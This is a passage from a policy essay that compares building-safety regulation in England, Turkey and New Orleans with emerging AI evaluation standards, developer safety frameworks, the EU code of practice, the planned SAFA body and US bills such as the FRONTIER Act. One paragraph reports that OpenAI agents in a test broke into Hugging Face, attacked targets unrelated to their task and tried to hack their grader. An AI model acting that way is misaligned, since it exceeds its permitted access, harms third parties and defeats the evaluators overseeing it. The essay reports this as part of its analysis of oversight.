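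Delay can be dangerous, because residents have to wait for approval of repairs that are supposed to make their buildings safe. In November 2026 the regulator had 292 live applications to repair existing buildings, covering more than 23,000 homes, and the median decision on such work took 32 weeks. The regulator says well-prepared applications move about 50% faster, so applicants caused part of the delay. But a body that must approve everything in advance needs enough expert staff from its first day, and this one evidently did not have them. An AI regulator with the same shortage would face developers who release new models every few months.

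These figures measure the regulator's speed and show little about whether buildings are safer. As of November 2026, no new tower that had passed gateway 2 under the regulator had reached the final assessment, and the regulator had not yet published data on enforcement.

The UK government is also still reorganizing the regulator. It left the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency, in January 2026 and now reports to the housing ministry. The inquiry recommended a single regulator for the whole construction industry. Creating one requires an act of Parliament, and the government plans to have it in place in 2028 or 2029, more than a decade after the fire.

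The panel has doubts about letting the present regulator both decide on tall buildings and oversee the whole building control system, because the regulator is then partly supervising itself. The panel suggests that the government consider moving decisions on tall buildings to a separate national body.

### Turkey's code and its exemptions

On 6 February 2023, two large earthquakes struck southern Turkey and northern Syria, killing more than 50,000 people in Turkey alone. Turkey had a modern earthquake code. According to the law firm DWF, the 1999 Marmara earthquake had led to stricter inspection and then to new design rules in 2007 and 2018. But many buildings were older than these rules, and a new code doesn't make an old building safer unless someone strengthens it. Enforcement was also a problem. Architectural Record's *Uneven Code Enforcement Seen in Earthquake-Damaged Buildings in Turkey*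 (2023) reported within days that it varied from one building to the next.

The state had also excused some buildings from the rules. Since the 1960s, Turkish governments have offered "construction amnesties", which let an owner pay a fee to legalise a building that has no safety certificate. More than 75,000 buildings in the earthquake area had been granted an amnesty, according to *Turkey earthquake reminds us regulation is as effective as compliance and enforcement*, an article by the software company Thentia that draws on BBC Turkish. A draft law for another amnesty was awaiting approval in parliament when the earthquakes struck.

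Amnesties had some justification, because millions of people already lived in illegal buildings and no government was going to demolish them all. Legal status can also give a household title to its home. But paying for an amnesty did not make any building stronger, and a builder who expects another one in a few years has less reason to follow the code today. A government could have kept most of the benefit by requiring an engineer's inspection first. Governments will also be tempted to exempt AI models that are already in wide use when a standard comes into force, because withdrawing them would anger their users.

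The 75,000 figure counts amnesties, not collapses. To measure how much harm the amnesties did, a researcher would need to compare the share of amnestied buildings that collapsed with the share among legal buildings of the same age and height on similar ground.

Under Law 4708, Turkey relies on private firms of architects and engineers to check that construction follows the rules, as Mondaq's *Compensation in Turkey for earthquake related damages* explains. Contractors used to hire the firm that inspected them. The government later began to assign firms by lot, which was also one of the changes in the Gujarat experiment. Comparing how buildings inspected under each system fared in the earthquakes could show whether the change worked, but a simple comparison would overstate the lottery's benefit because the buildings inspected by assigned firms would also be the newest.

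Choosing the inspector fairly also doesn't guarantee that the inspector tests the right thing. A laboratory can test only the concrete sample it receives, which may not be what the contractor poured. Turkish rules from February 2024 tighten the requirements for engineers to be present when contractors pour concrete and standardise the custody of samples, according to Chambers' *Construction Law 2025* (2025). Celotex's test wall had a similar problem, because it didn't match the wall it was supposed to represent.

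Much of the detailed evidence on individual buildings comes from criminal cases. The New Arab's *Never on the stand* followed these investigations for a year and concluded that Turkish officials faced no consequences for the deaths. Prosecutors look for a person who broke the law. They have less reason to ask why a legislature granted an amnesty, which was legal, so their files may overstate the contractors' role relative to the state's.

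### Inspections that nobody made

On 12 October 2019, the upper floors of the Hard Rock Hotel, then under construction in New Orleans, collapsed and killed three workers. City records showed that an inspector had approved pouring concrete on the upper floors on 1 October. Journalists compared the inspection records with data from GPS trackers that the city had fitted to its inspectors' vehicles. No vehicle from the permits department came within four blocks of the site on 1 October, according to Audacy's *N.O. building inspectors potentially lied about inspecting Hard Rock site*. WWL-TV and a local newspaper found at least six such mismatches at the hotel in 2019. Because the trackers recorded the movements of vehicles rather than inspectors, one mismatch might have an innocent explanation, but six are harder to explain.

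Other safeguards had also failed. Simmerman and Hammer (2020) found that one inspector who signed off on work at the hotel appeared to be certified only for houses, and that another had approved at least four early stages before obtaining a commercial licence.

New Orleans's inspector general then audited the city's building inspections from April 2019 to March 2020. Inspectors had not shown up for 20% of the inspections the auditors examined, according to the New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General's report shows building safety inspections lacking prior to Hard Rock* (2022). WGNO reported that nearly half of inspections took ten minutes or less.

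Missed inspections may have contributed to the hotel's collapse, but the city-wide figure makes that harder to infer. Suppose a building needs ten inspections and inspectors skip one in five at random. Then 89% of buildings will have at least one skipped inspection, including most of those that never collapse. An investigator looking into any collapse in the city would probably find one, even if skipping inspections made no difference. And if the cause was a design error, an inspector watching the concrete being poured might not have noticed it.

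Inquiries into the other cases also cannot show how often the same weaknesses do no harm, or how many disasters a flawed system prevented. Hundreds of tall buildings in England had cladding like Grenfell's, and most never had a serious fire. Dade County's inspectors also rushed their inspections of houses that Andrew's strongest winds missed. An inquiry can still show in detail how a system broke, and it often obtains documents that no researcher would ever see.

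That requires examining ordinary cases as well as failures, as the New Orleans auditors did. They needed only the inspectors' reports and an independent record of where the inspectors' cars had been. AI developers keep a comparable record in the computing logs of their tests. A regulator with access to these logs could pick evaluation reports at random and check whether the developer ran each test on the model it released, how many times it ran the test, and whether it reported every result.

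## Who writes AI evaluation standards now

AI evaluation has no equivalent of the International Code Council (ICC). About a dozen organisations write rules for testing models or plan to, and very few of their texts are binding. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says the political push for standards is producing "a cacophony rather than solutions".

| Writer | Who settles the text | Who pays | Must anyone follow it? |
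|---|---|---|---|
| Each frontier developer, in its own framework | Company leaders, with some board oversight | The company | California requires large developers to follow the framework they publish |
| Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association | Member companies | Member companies | No |
| NIST and CAISI, in the US Commerce Department | Agency staff, after public comment | US government | No |
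| UK AI Security Institute | Institute staff | UK government | No |
| International network of government institutes | Its ten members | Their governments | No |
| AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testers | Member organisations | Member organisations | No |
| MLCommons, an industry and research consortium | Working groups of members | Mainly members | No |
| ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | National standards bodies, by vote | Member fees and sales of standards | Only if a law or contract cites the standard |
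| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs, with the European Commission's approval | Largely the EU | Only companies that sign, though the law behind it binds everyone |
| European standards committees | National standards bodies, by weighted vote | Members, with EU funding | No, but following a harmonised standard brings a legal advantage |
| SAFA, the planned industry body | Undecided | Not announced | No |

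### The developers' own thresholds

The developers' frameworks matter most at present because they define which test results are too dangerous. Most of the other texts explain how to run a test but do not set that limit. At least 12 companies had published a framework by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025).

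Three companies' 2025 frameworks set different limits on how much a model could help with biological weapons. OpenAI's limit was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice with a basic technical background. Anthropic's was significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind's was a substantial increase in the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. The frameworks' baselines for comparison also differed. OpenAI's was the tools available in 2021, so a trial whose control group used the latest search engines, with AI built in, could understate uplift as OpenAI defined it.

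None of these definitions contains a number, so the company must set one when it designs the test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, a model it released in May 2025, describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. Those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold increase would mean significant additional risk. It still applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. A less cautious company could have treated the same result as a pass.

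Company insiders also make the final decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so its standard depends partly on how careful its competitors are. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly.

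California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, much as if a state required each builder to write a building code and then obey it. California's law makes it harder for a company to ignore an inconvenient promise, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' main attempt to work together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It has published reports on assessing dangerous capabilities, including a classification of biological safety tests, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It does not set a threshold that every member must use.

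### What governments have published

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than most of the other public bodies because developers give it access before release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. All five companies take part voluntarily.

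CAISI's parent agency, NIST, publishes advice for anyone who runs AI tests. AI 800-2, a draft from early 2026, covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. NIST invites public comment on its drafts, but its staff write the final text. The advice is voluntary, although a contract or law could later make it binding by citing it, as building codes do with ASCE 7.

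The White House has a separate framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, which the public can't read. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to complete it by 1 August, and they met the deadline. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing in early August. After the briefing, Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the government would not publish the framework. CEPA describes the American benchmarking process that began in June as classified.

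It makes sense to keep some test questions secret, because a developer could train a model on them and some would help an attacker. But those reasons don't apply to the whole framework. The government could publish who runs the tests, how a company can dispute a result and what happens after a bad one without revealing any questions. Semafor also notes that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in to rules they had not seen.

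The UK AI Security Institute has influenced testing mostly through its tools. It built Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and has published its methods for eliciting a model's abilities. Nobody has to use Inspect, but if most testers do, its default settings will affect their results even though no committee has voted on those settings.

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide to automated evaluations from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends Inspect and one other software package. The guide builds on NIST's draft and is for *third-party evaluators*, testers who don't work for the developer. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

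The guide leaves out most of the tests that matter for catastrophic risk. It does not cover human uplift studies such as the novice biology trial, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or tests of *agents* (AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools). It also does not cover how to interpret results. The network's members have agreed on advice for automated tests, which are the easiest to standardise. They chose these because new evaluators will probably run them first, and they may cover the others later.

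### How much one requirement leaves to the tester

Testers usually try several wordings of the instructions to a model, because poor wording can hide an ability. One of the guide's most specific requirements is that testers must not choose the wording using the same questions they use for the final score. The guide calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

Suppose a model gets half of all questions right, however they are worded. A tester tries 20 wordings on the same 50 questions and reports the best result. If the results vary independently, the reported score will average about 63%, with the extra 13 points due to luck.

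The guide therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets. The tester looks at two to five questions by hand, uses 70% to 80% to tune the instructions, and keeps the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. According to a footnote, these percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute size of the sets is usually what matters, so they are not a fixed requirement that an auditor could check the way a building inspector counts nails.

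The difference can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a test has 200 questions, a developer must act if its model scores 60% or more, and the model's true rate is 65%. A tester who tunes on 160 questions and keeps 40 for the final score has about a 20% chance of getting a result below 60% and missing the danger. Tuning on 50 and keeping 150 lowers that chance to about 9%. Both testers follow the guide if they document and explain the split.

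The tester also decides how many attempts the model gets and how to combine them. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, its average score is 20%. If the test counts a problem as solved when any of ten independent attempts succeeds, the score is 89%. Either score can be the right one to use. A hacker can try ten ways into a computer and see which one works, so the higher score is more relevant. Someone following instructions for a dangerous experiment may not be able to tell the one good answer from nine bad ones, so the average may be more relevant. The guide tells evaluators to choose a method that fits what they want to measure, which requires a judgment about the threat.

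This flexibility makes sense in advice for many kinds of test, but it would be a weakness in a law. An auditor could check whether the tester had explained each choice but would have no basis for rejecting a poor one. The guide also recommends that testers keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, record the exact version of the model, and label each run as debugging, development or final. With those records, an auditor could repeat the test with different choices.

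### Evaluators and standards committees

Independent evaluators have started to write rules for their own working conditions. Organisations including METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, launched the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent, including the evaluator's access to the model and freedom to report what it finds. The standard addresses the problem the Gujarat experiment exposed, but the forum cannot make developers accept its terms, so an evaluator that insists on them may lose work to one that doesn't.

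MLCommons, best known for benchmarks of computer speed, has gone further towards a graded test. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests chatbots with about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate and advice on weapons. Half the prompts are secret, so developers can't train on them. The middle grade, "good", means a system gives roughly as many unsafe answers as a set of reference models. The top grade requires fewer than one unsafe answer in a thousand.

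Grading a system against other models makes its score easy to understand, but a system that compares well with them may still not be safe enough. AILuminate also covers mostly everyday misuse, and a high grade may reflect a chatbot's refusals rather than a lack of dangerous abilities.

Formal standards bodies work more slowly and write more general standards. A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes international AI standards. Each participating country has one vote, and a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. National delegations usually include company employees.

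The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work but does not limit what a model may do. ISO/IEC 42119-8 is more relevant and will cover benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Its editor, James Gealy, works for the non-profit SaferAI and co-edits a European standard on risk management, according to FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026).

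*Safety Frameworks and Standards* compares developers' frameworks with international standards and finds that the standards are often abstract, were not written for frontier AI and are updated too slowly. It recommends combining the standards' rigour with the frameworks' attention to frontier risks. A combined standard would need thresholds, which the developers' frameworks contain but international standards rarely do. It would also need an outside check, such as the vote that international standards go through, because the developers' frameworks have none.

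Appia, a new organisation, plans to turn international standards into criteria that assessors can apply. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports Appia and says that Appia's specifications will let third parties check models, infrastructure and applications. This role is similar to that of the ICC Evaluation Service, and Appia would have the same conflict of interest if it depended on the companies it helped to assess.

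### The European Union's code and its late standards

The European Union has given AI evaluation rules more legal force than the United States has. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It describes these duties only in general terms and leaves the details to a code of practice and, eventually, to standards.

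The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the code. It appointed independent experts as chairs, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on three drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The participants did not vote, so the chairs decided which comments to accept. The chairs finished the code in July 2025, more than two months late, and the Commission and the member states approved it on 1 August.

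Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't must show this in some other way. American building codes have a similar clause, which lets a builder use another method if it is at least as good. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

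The code lets each company set much of the threshold itself. A signatory must define its own risk tiers, say which are acceptable and explain why. The code is stricter about tests. The international network notes that an appendix requires evaluations to be valid under test conditions, informative about the real world and reproducible. Companies must normally bring in independent evaluators too. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched and found nobody qualified, so a shortage of qualified evaluators would loosen the rule.

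*Harmonised standards* would carry more legal weight than the code. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and accepted, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them through their joint AI committee, JTC 21, and national standards bodies vote on them.

In 2023 the Commission asked for the first AI standards, which cover "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let the most delayed drafts skip the final vote if they did well enough in an earlier one. The next month, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

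Frontier models have no harmonised standard yet, so the code still serves in place of one. It took less than a year to write, partly because the chairs did not have to win a vote among dozens of national bodies. But the American developers began to plan their own standards body just after the EU gained the power to enforce the code.

### From a proposed regulator to an industry body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. According to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, he wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) rather than create a new federal agency.

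FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, which fund it through fees. It relies heavily on the government. Federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join, and FINRA can expel a firm, which effectively puts it out of the brokerage business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A copy of FINRA without a law behind it could not make anyone join, and no public body could overrule it.

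Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first sought a body with government involvement. The White House considered one and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. Stan (2026) says in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the order failed to win enough support within the administration. Both accounts may be true, since the executives' opposition could have weakened that support. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

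In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group with more than 120 members, proposed guidelines called SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

The issue became more urgent when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He called on frontier companies in democratic countries to set common safety standards and limit how fast they advance, but acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle because an agreement among rivals to slow down looks much like a cartel.

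The companies had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

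SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add resources, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. If SAFA did everything under discussion, one private body would write the standards, test models against them and decide who was qualified to audit, whereas the ICC leaves permits and inspections to local officials.

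SAFA's standards would be voluntary, according to the Hong Kong site now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The founders could still bind themselves by contract or agree to publish the name of any member that failed an audit. But a company that disliked the rules could leave unless customers, insurers or a government required membership.

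The reports say more about who might run SAFA than about who would vote. The names under discussion for chief executive, chair and other posts included:

- Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026 and before that a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
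- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor

The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The three companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about the chief executive's job but had not formally contacted everyone on the list. Several of these people have the standing to resist pressure from a founding company. But as Christiano's roles show, it will be hard to find experts without ties to the developers or to the public body that tests their models. Rules on seats, majorities and the publication of votes proved important at the ICC, but SAFA's are not public.

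SAFA would also decide which models count as "frontier" and therefore fall under its standards. The first round was not expected to cover Meta or many developers of *open models*, which anyone can download and run, but SAFA could include them if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out creates a gap, because a dangerous open model is harder to withdraw than one that runs only on its developer's computers. Including them could cause a different problem. Critics within the industry worry that the three founders would write entry rules with little input from their competitors, especially those with open models.

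Some critics doubt that the new body would solve much. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating another organisation. The forum is some evidence of this, since the same companies are planning another body to agree on standards three years after the forum was founded. Stan reports that Bill Gates said in the same month that self-regulation was insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised self-regulation.

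On 29 September, five days after the report on SAFA, Trump and the leading AI companies announced a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Meta was among them, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, so the accord reaches a company that SAFA might not cover at first. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord calls for outside audits as well as internal ones, and outside auditors need a standard to audit against, which SAFA, CAISI or any of the other bodies could write.

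Open Magazine reported that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include testing and auditing, so at least one of SAFA's planned founders wanted a law as well as an industry body. By early December 2026, the companies had not announced SAFA's launch.

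## What laws and bills say about adopting AI standards and licensing auditors

American AI laws mostly give legal force to rules that each developer writes for itself, whereas a city that adopts a building code adopts rules written by someone other than the builder. Bills in Congress would add outside auditors, and one of the most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would have some of those auditors propose the tests they use. The important questions about each law or bill are who writes the standard, who makes it binding, who picks and pays the auditor, who can stop a release, and what happens to state law.

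### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model needs stricter rules. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must explain the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but the law doesn't set any. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

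SB 53 doesn't require an audit, and it gives no official the power to delay a release. The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. But since no auditor reports to the state, most evidence of a violation would have to come from the company's own reports or from its employees, whom the law protects if they speak up about catastrophic risks. SB 53 also stops cities and counties from adding their own rules on how these developers manage catastrophic risk.

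On 9 September 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), outside bodies that assess AI models or developers. AB 1405 covers AI auditors more generally. Designation could help insurers and customers identify competent assessors. But using an IVO is voluntary, so a developer that expects an unfavourable report can decline to commission one.

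New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's SB 53 but requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois has a related law, SB 315.

### Three tiers of developer

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. Three Democrats and two other Republicans are also sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

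| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with the government |
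| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed IVO |

A developer has to meet both financial tests to enter a tier. A company that raised $20 billion and spent it all on training, but had sold almost nothing, would stay in the bottom tier and need neither a framework nor an auditor. The revenue test spares companies that can't yet afford compliance, but a company that can spend $20 billion on training can also afford an audit, and its model isn't less dangerous because it has few customers.

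The bill creates the position of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review these thresholds at least every two years and may raise but not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold and include them.

### Who would set the limits

The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days of enactment, after public notice and comment, and then review them every year. SB 53 gives no agency this job. It is unclear how much of the standard the government would write, because the regulations must address risk thresholds but the bill describes these as the thresholds that the developer uses. An Under Secretary might set a number, such as the uplift in a novice biology trial at which stricter safeguards apply, or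 might only require each company to choose a number and explain it.

The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes developers' frameworks as conforming to the minimum requirements set by regulation. But section 4 of the bill, which sets developers' duties and the fines for violating them, does not require developers to follow those regulations. A court might well read the bill's sections together and conclude that developers must comply, but a company facing a fine could argue that they need not.

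Each developer must also explain in its framework how it incorporates widely accepted national, international and industry practices. This clause could give some legal weight to standards from NIST, ISO or SAFA, the planned industry body. Unlike a building ordinance, however, it doesn't cite a specific text and edition, so developers would have considerable choice about which standards to follow.

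The bill requires the largest developers to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning they must reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only listed kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without human oversight or help with a biological weapon.

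This is a performance standard, and a lenient one if assessors simply compare expected values. If a model's expected benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of a catastrophe is below 5%. If the expected benefits were $200 billion, the chance would only have to be below 20%. A developer that passed would not have to reduce the risk further, even if doing so would cost little. By contrast, a builder must install the roof ties that a building code requires, however valuable the house is.

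The definition does not require assessors to calculate this way, and a cautious assessor could give catastrophes more weight. But unlike a building code, the FRONTIER Act has no prescriptive rules to serve as a benchmark, so the result depends heavily on who does the assessing.

### Two kinds of audit

Every large developer would have to hire a third party each year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor would need expertise in frontier model safety but no licence. The developer would have to give the auditor access to records, staff and systems, but could require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, with restrictions on note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

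The bill includes some protection against conflicts of interest. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year, so the bill doesn't remove the pressure that the Gujarat experiment addressed.

A compliance auditor also can't fault a company for having a weak framework. If a company promises to run one small uplift trial before each release and does so, the auditor should report that it complied.

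The second audit, by a licensed IVO, is meant to fill this gap. It applies only to very large developers and covers whether the framework and the company's governance and safeguards are good enough, including for unreleased models that the company uses internally. The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes before the government sees the findings. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that response would be enough.

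Under this bill, too, the developer picks and pays the IVO. But the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for reasons that include reproducing an earlier finding. These checks are discretionary, unlike the repeat measurements in Gujarat, which were random and routine. An IVO that doesn't expect to be checked would have less reason to be careful.

The public would see a redacted version of each IVO report. The bill exempts the reports and supporting materials held by the Under Secretary from the federal Freedom of Information Act, so open-records requests like those that exposed the ICC's seating agreement would fail. The bill lets state and federal officials, but not journalists or rival evaluators, challenge a redaction they consider too broad.

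### Auditors that propose their own tests

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan must set out the benchmarks, metrics and methods the organisation proposes to use, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers make them, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk mitigation in the models it assesses. Panels of experts on particular risks may advise on the decision.

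Under the bill, the auditor would write part of the standard. Congress would define the result in general terms, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, and each IVO would propose the tests. ICC Evaluation Service has a similar role for new building products, but building officials vote on its criteria after a public hearing. The bill does not require a hearing on an IVO's plan, or even that the plan be published.

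A good reason to give auditors this role is that an IVO working with models every week should notice and replace an outdated test sooner than an agency that has to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking. Competing IVOs might also find better methods than a single government laboratory would.

Developers may choose the IVO with the easiest tests. Two licensed IVOs could give the same model very different scores if one averaged the results of its attempts and the other counted a single success in ten attempts as a pass. A developer that wanted a low score for dangerous abilities could then hire the IVO that averages. The Under Secretary could prevent this by setting the counting method in the minimum requirements, but each choice fixed by regulation leaves IVOs less freedom to improve their tests.

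The licensing test may be too strict to work, because no plan can *ensure* that a model's benefits outweigh its risks when nobody can measure either with much confidence. The duty to retain an IVO begins, at the earliest, a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. If the Under Secretary applied the test literally and licensed nobody, the duty would never begin. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and issued a licence the same day, developers would have about 18 months from enactment before the duty began.

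### Losing a licence

The licensing regulations would have to list findings that require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence. The bill sets six as a minimum:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
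- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It fails to meet its other duties under the bill.

The fourth ground does not apply if the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report what they find, since a warning on the record protects their licence. It may also encourage them to list every weakness they can think of, making it harder for officials to pick out the serious ones.

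Officials would also have trouble telling whether a model had failed. Suppose an IVO wrongly approves ten models, each of which has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the risks are independent, there is about a 90% chance that no catastrophe occurs that year and the IVO's record looks perfect. Similarly, the record of Dade County's building inspectors looked good for decades because no major hurricane came. A government that wants to find poor auditors before a disaster would have to repeat some of their tests.

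Revocation is the main sanction because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that victims can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, resulted from wilful misconduct, so a careless IVO would never have to pay them. Without some immunity, though, perhaps few organisations would accept the work, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them.

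### Stopping a model

The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of the certificate of occupancy. A developer could release a model before its IVO has finished its work, and an unfavourable report would not in itself block the release. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to define by regulation when a correction becomes mandatory.

The power to stop a model belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, the Under Secretary's superior. The Secretary can issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that reaches the same conclusion must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

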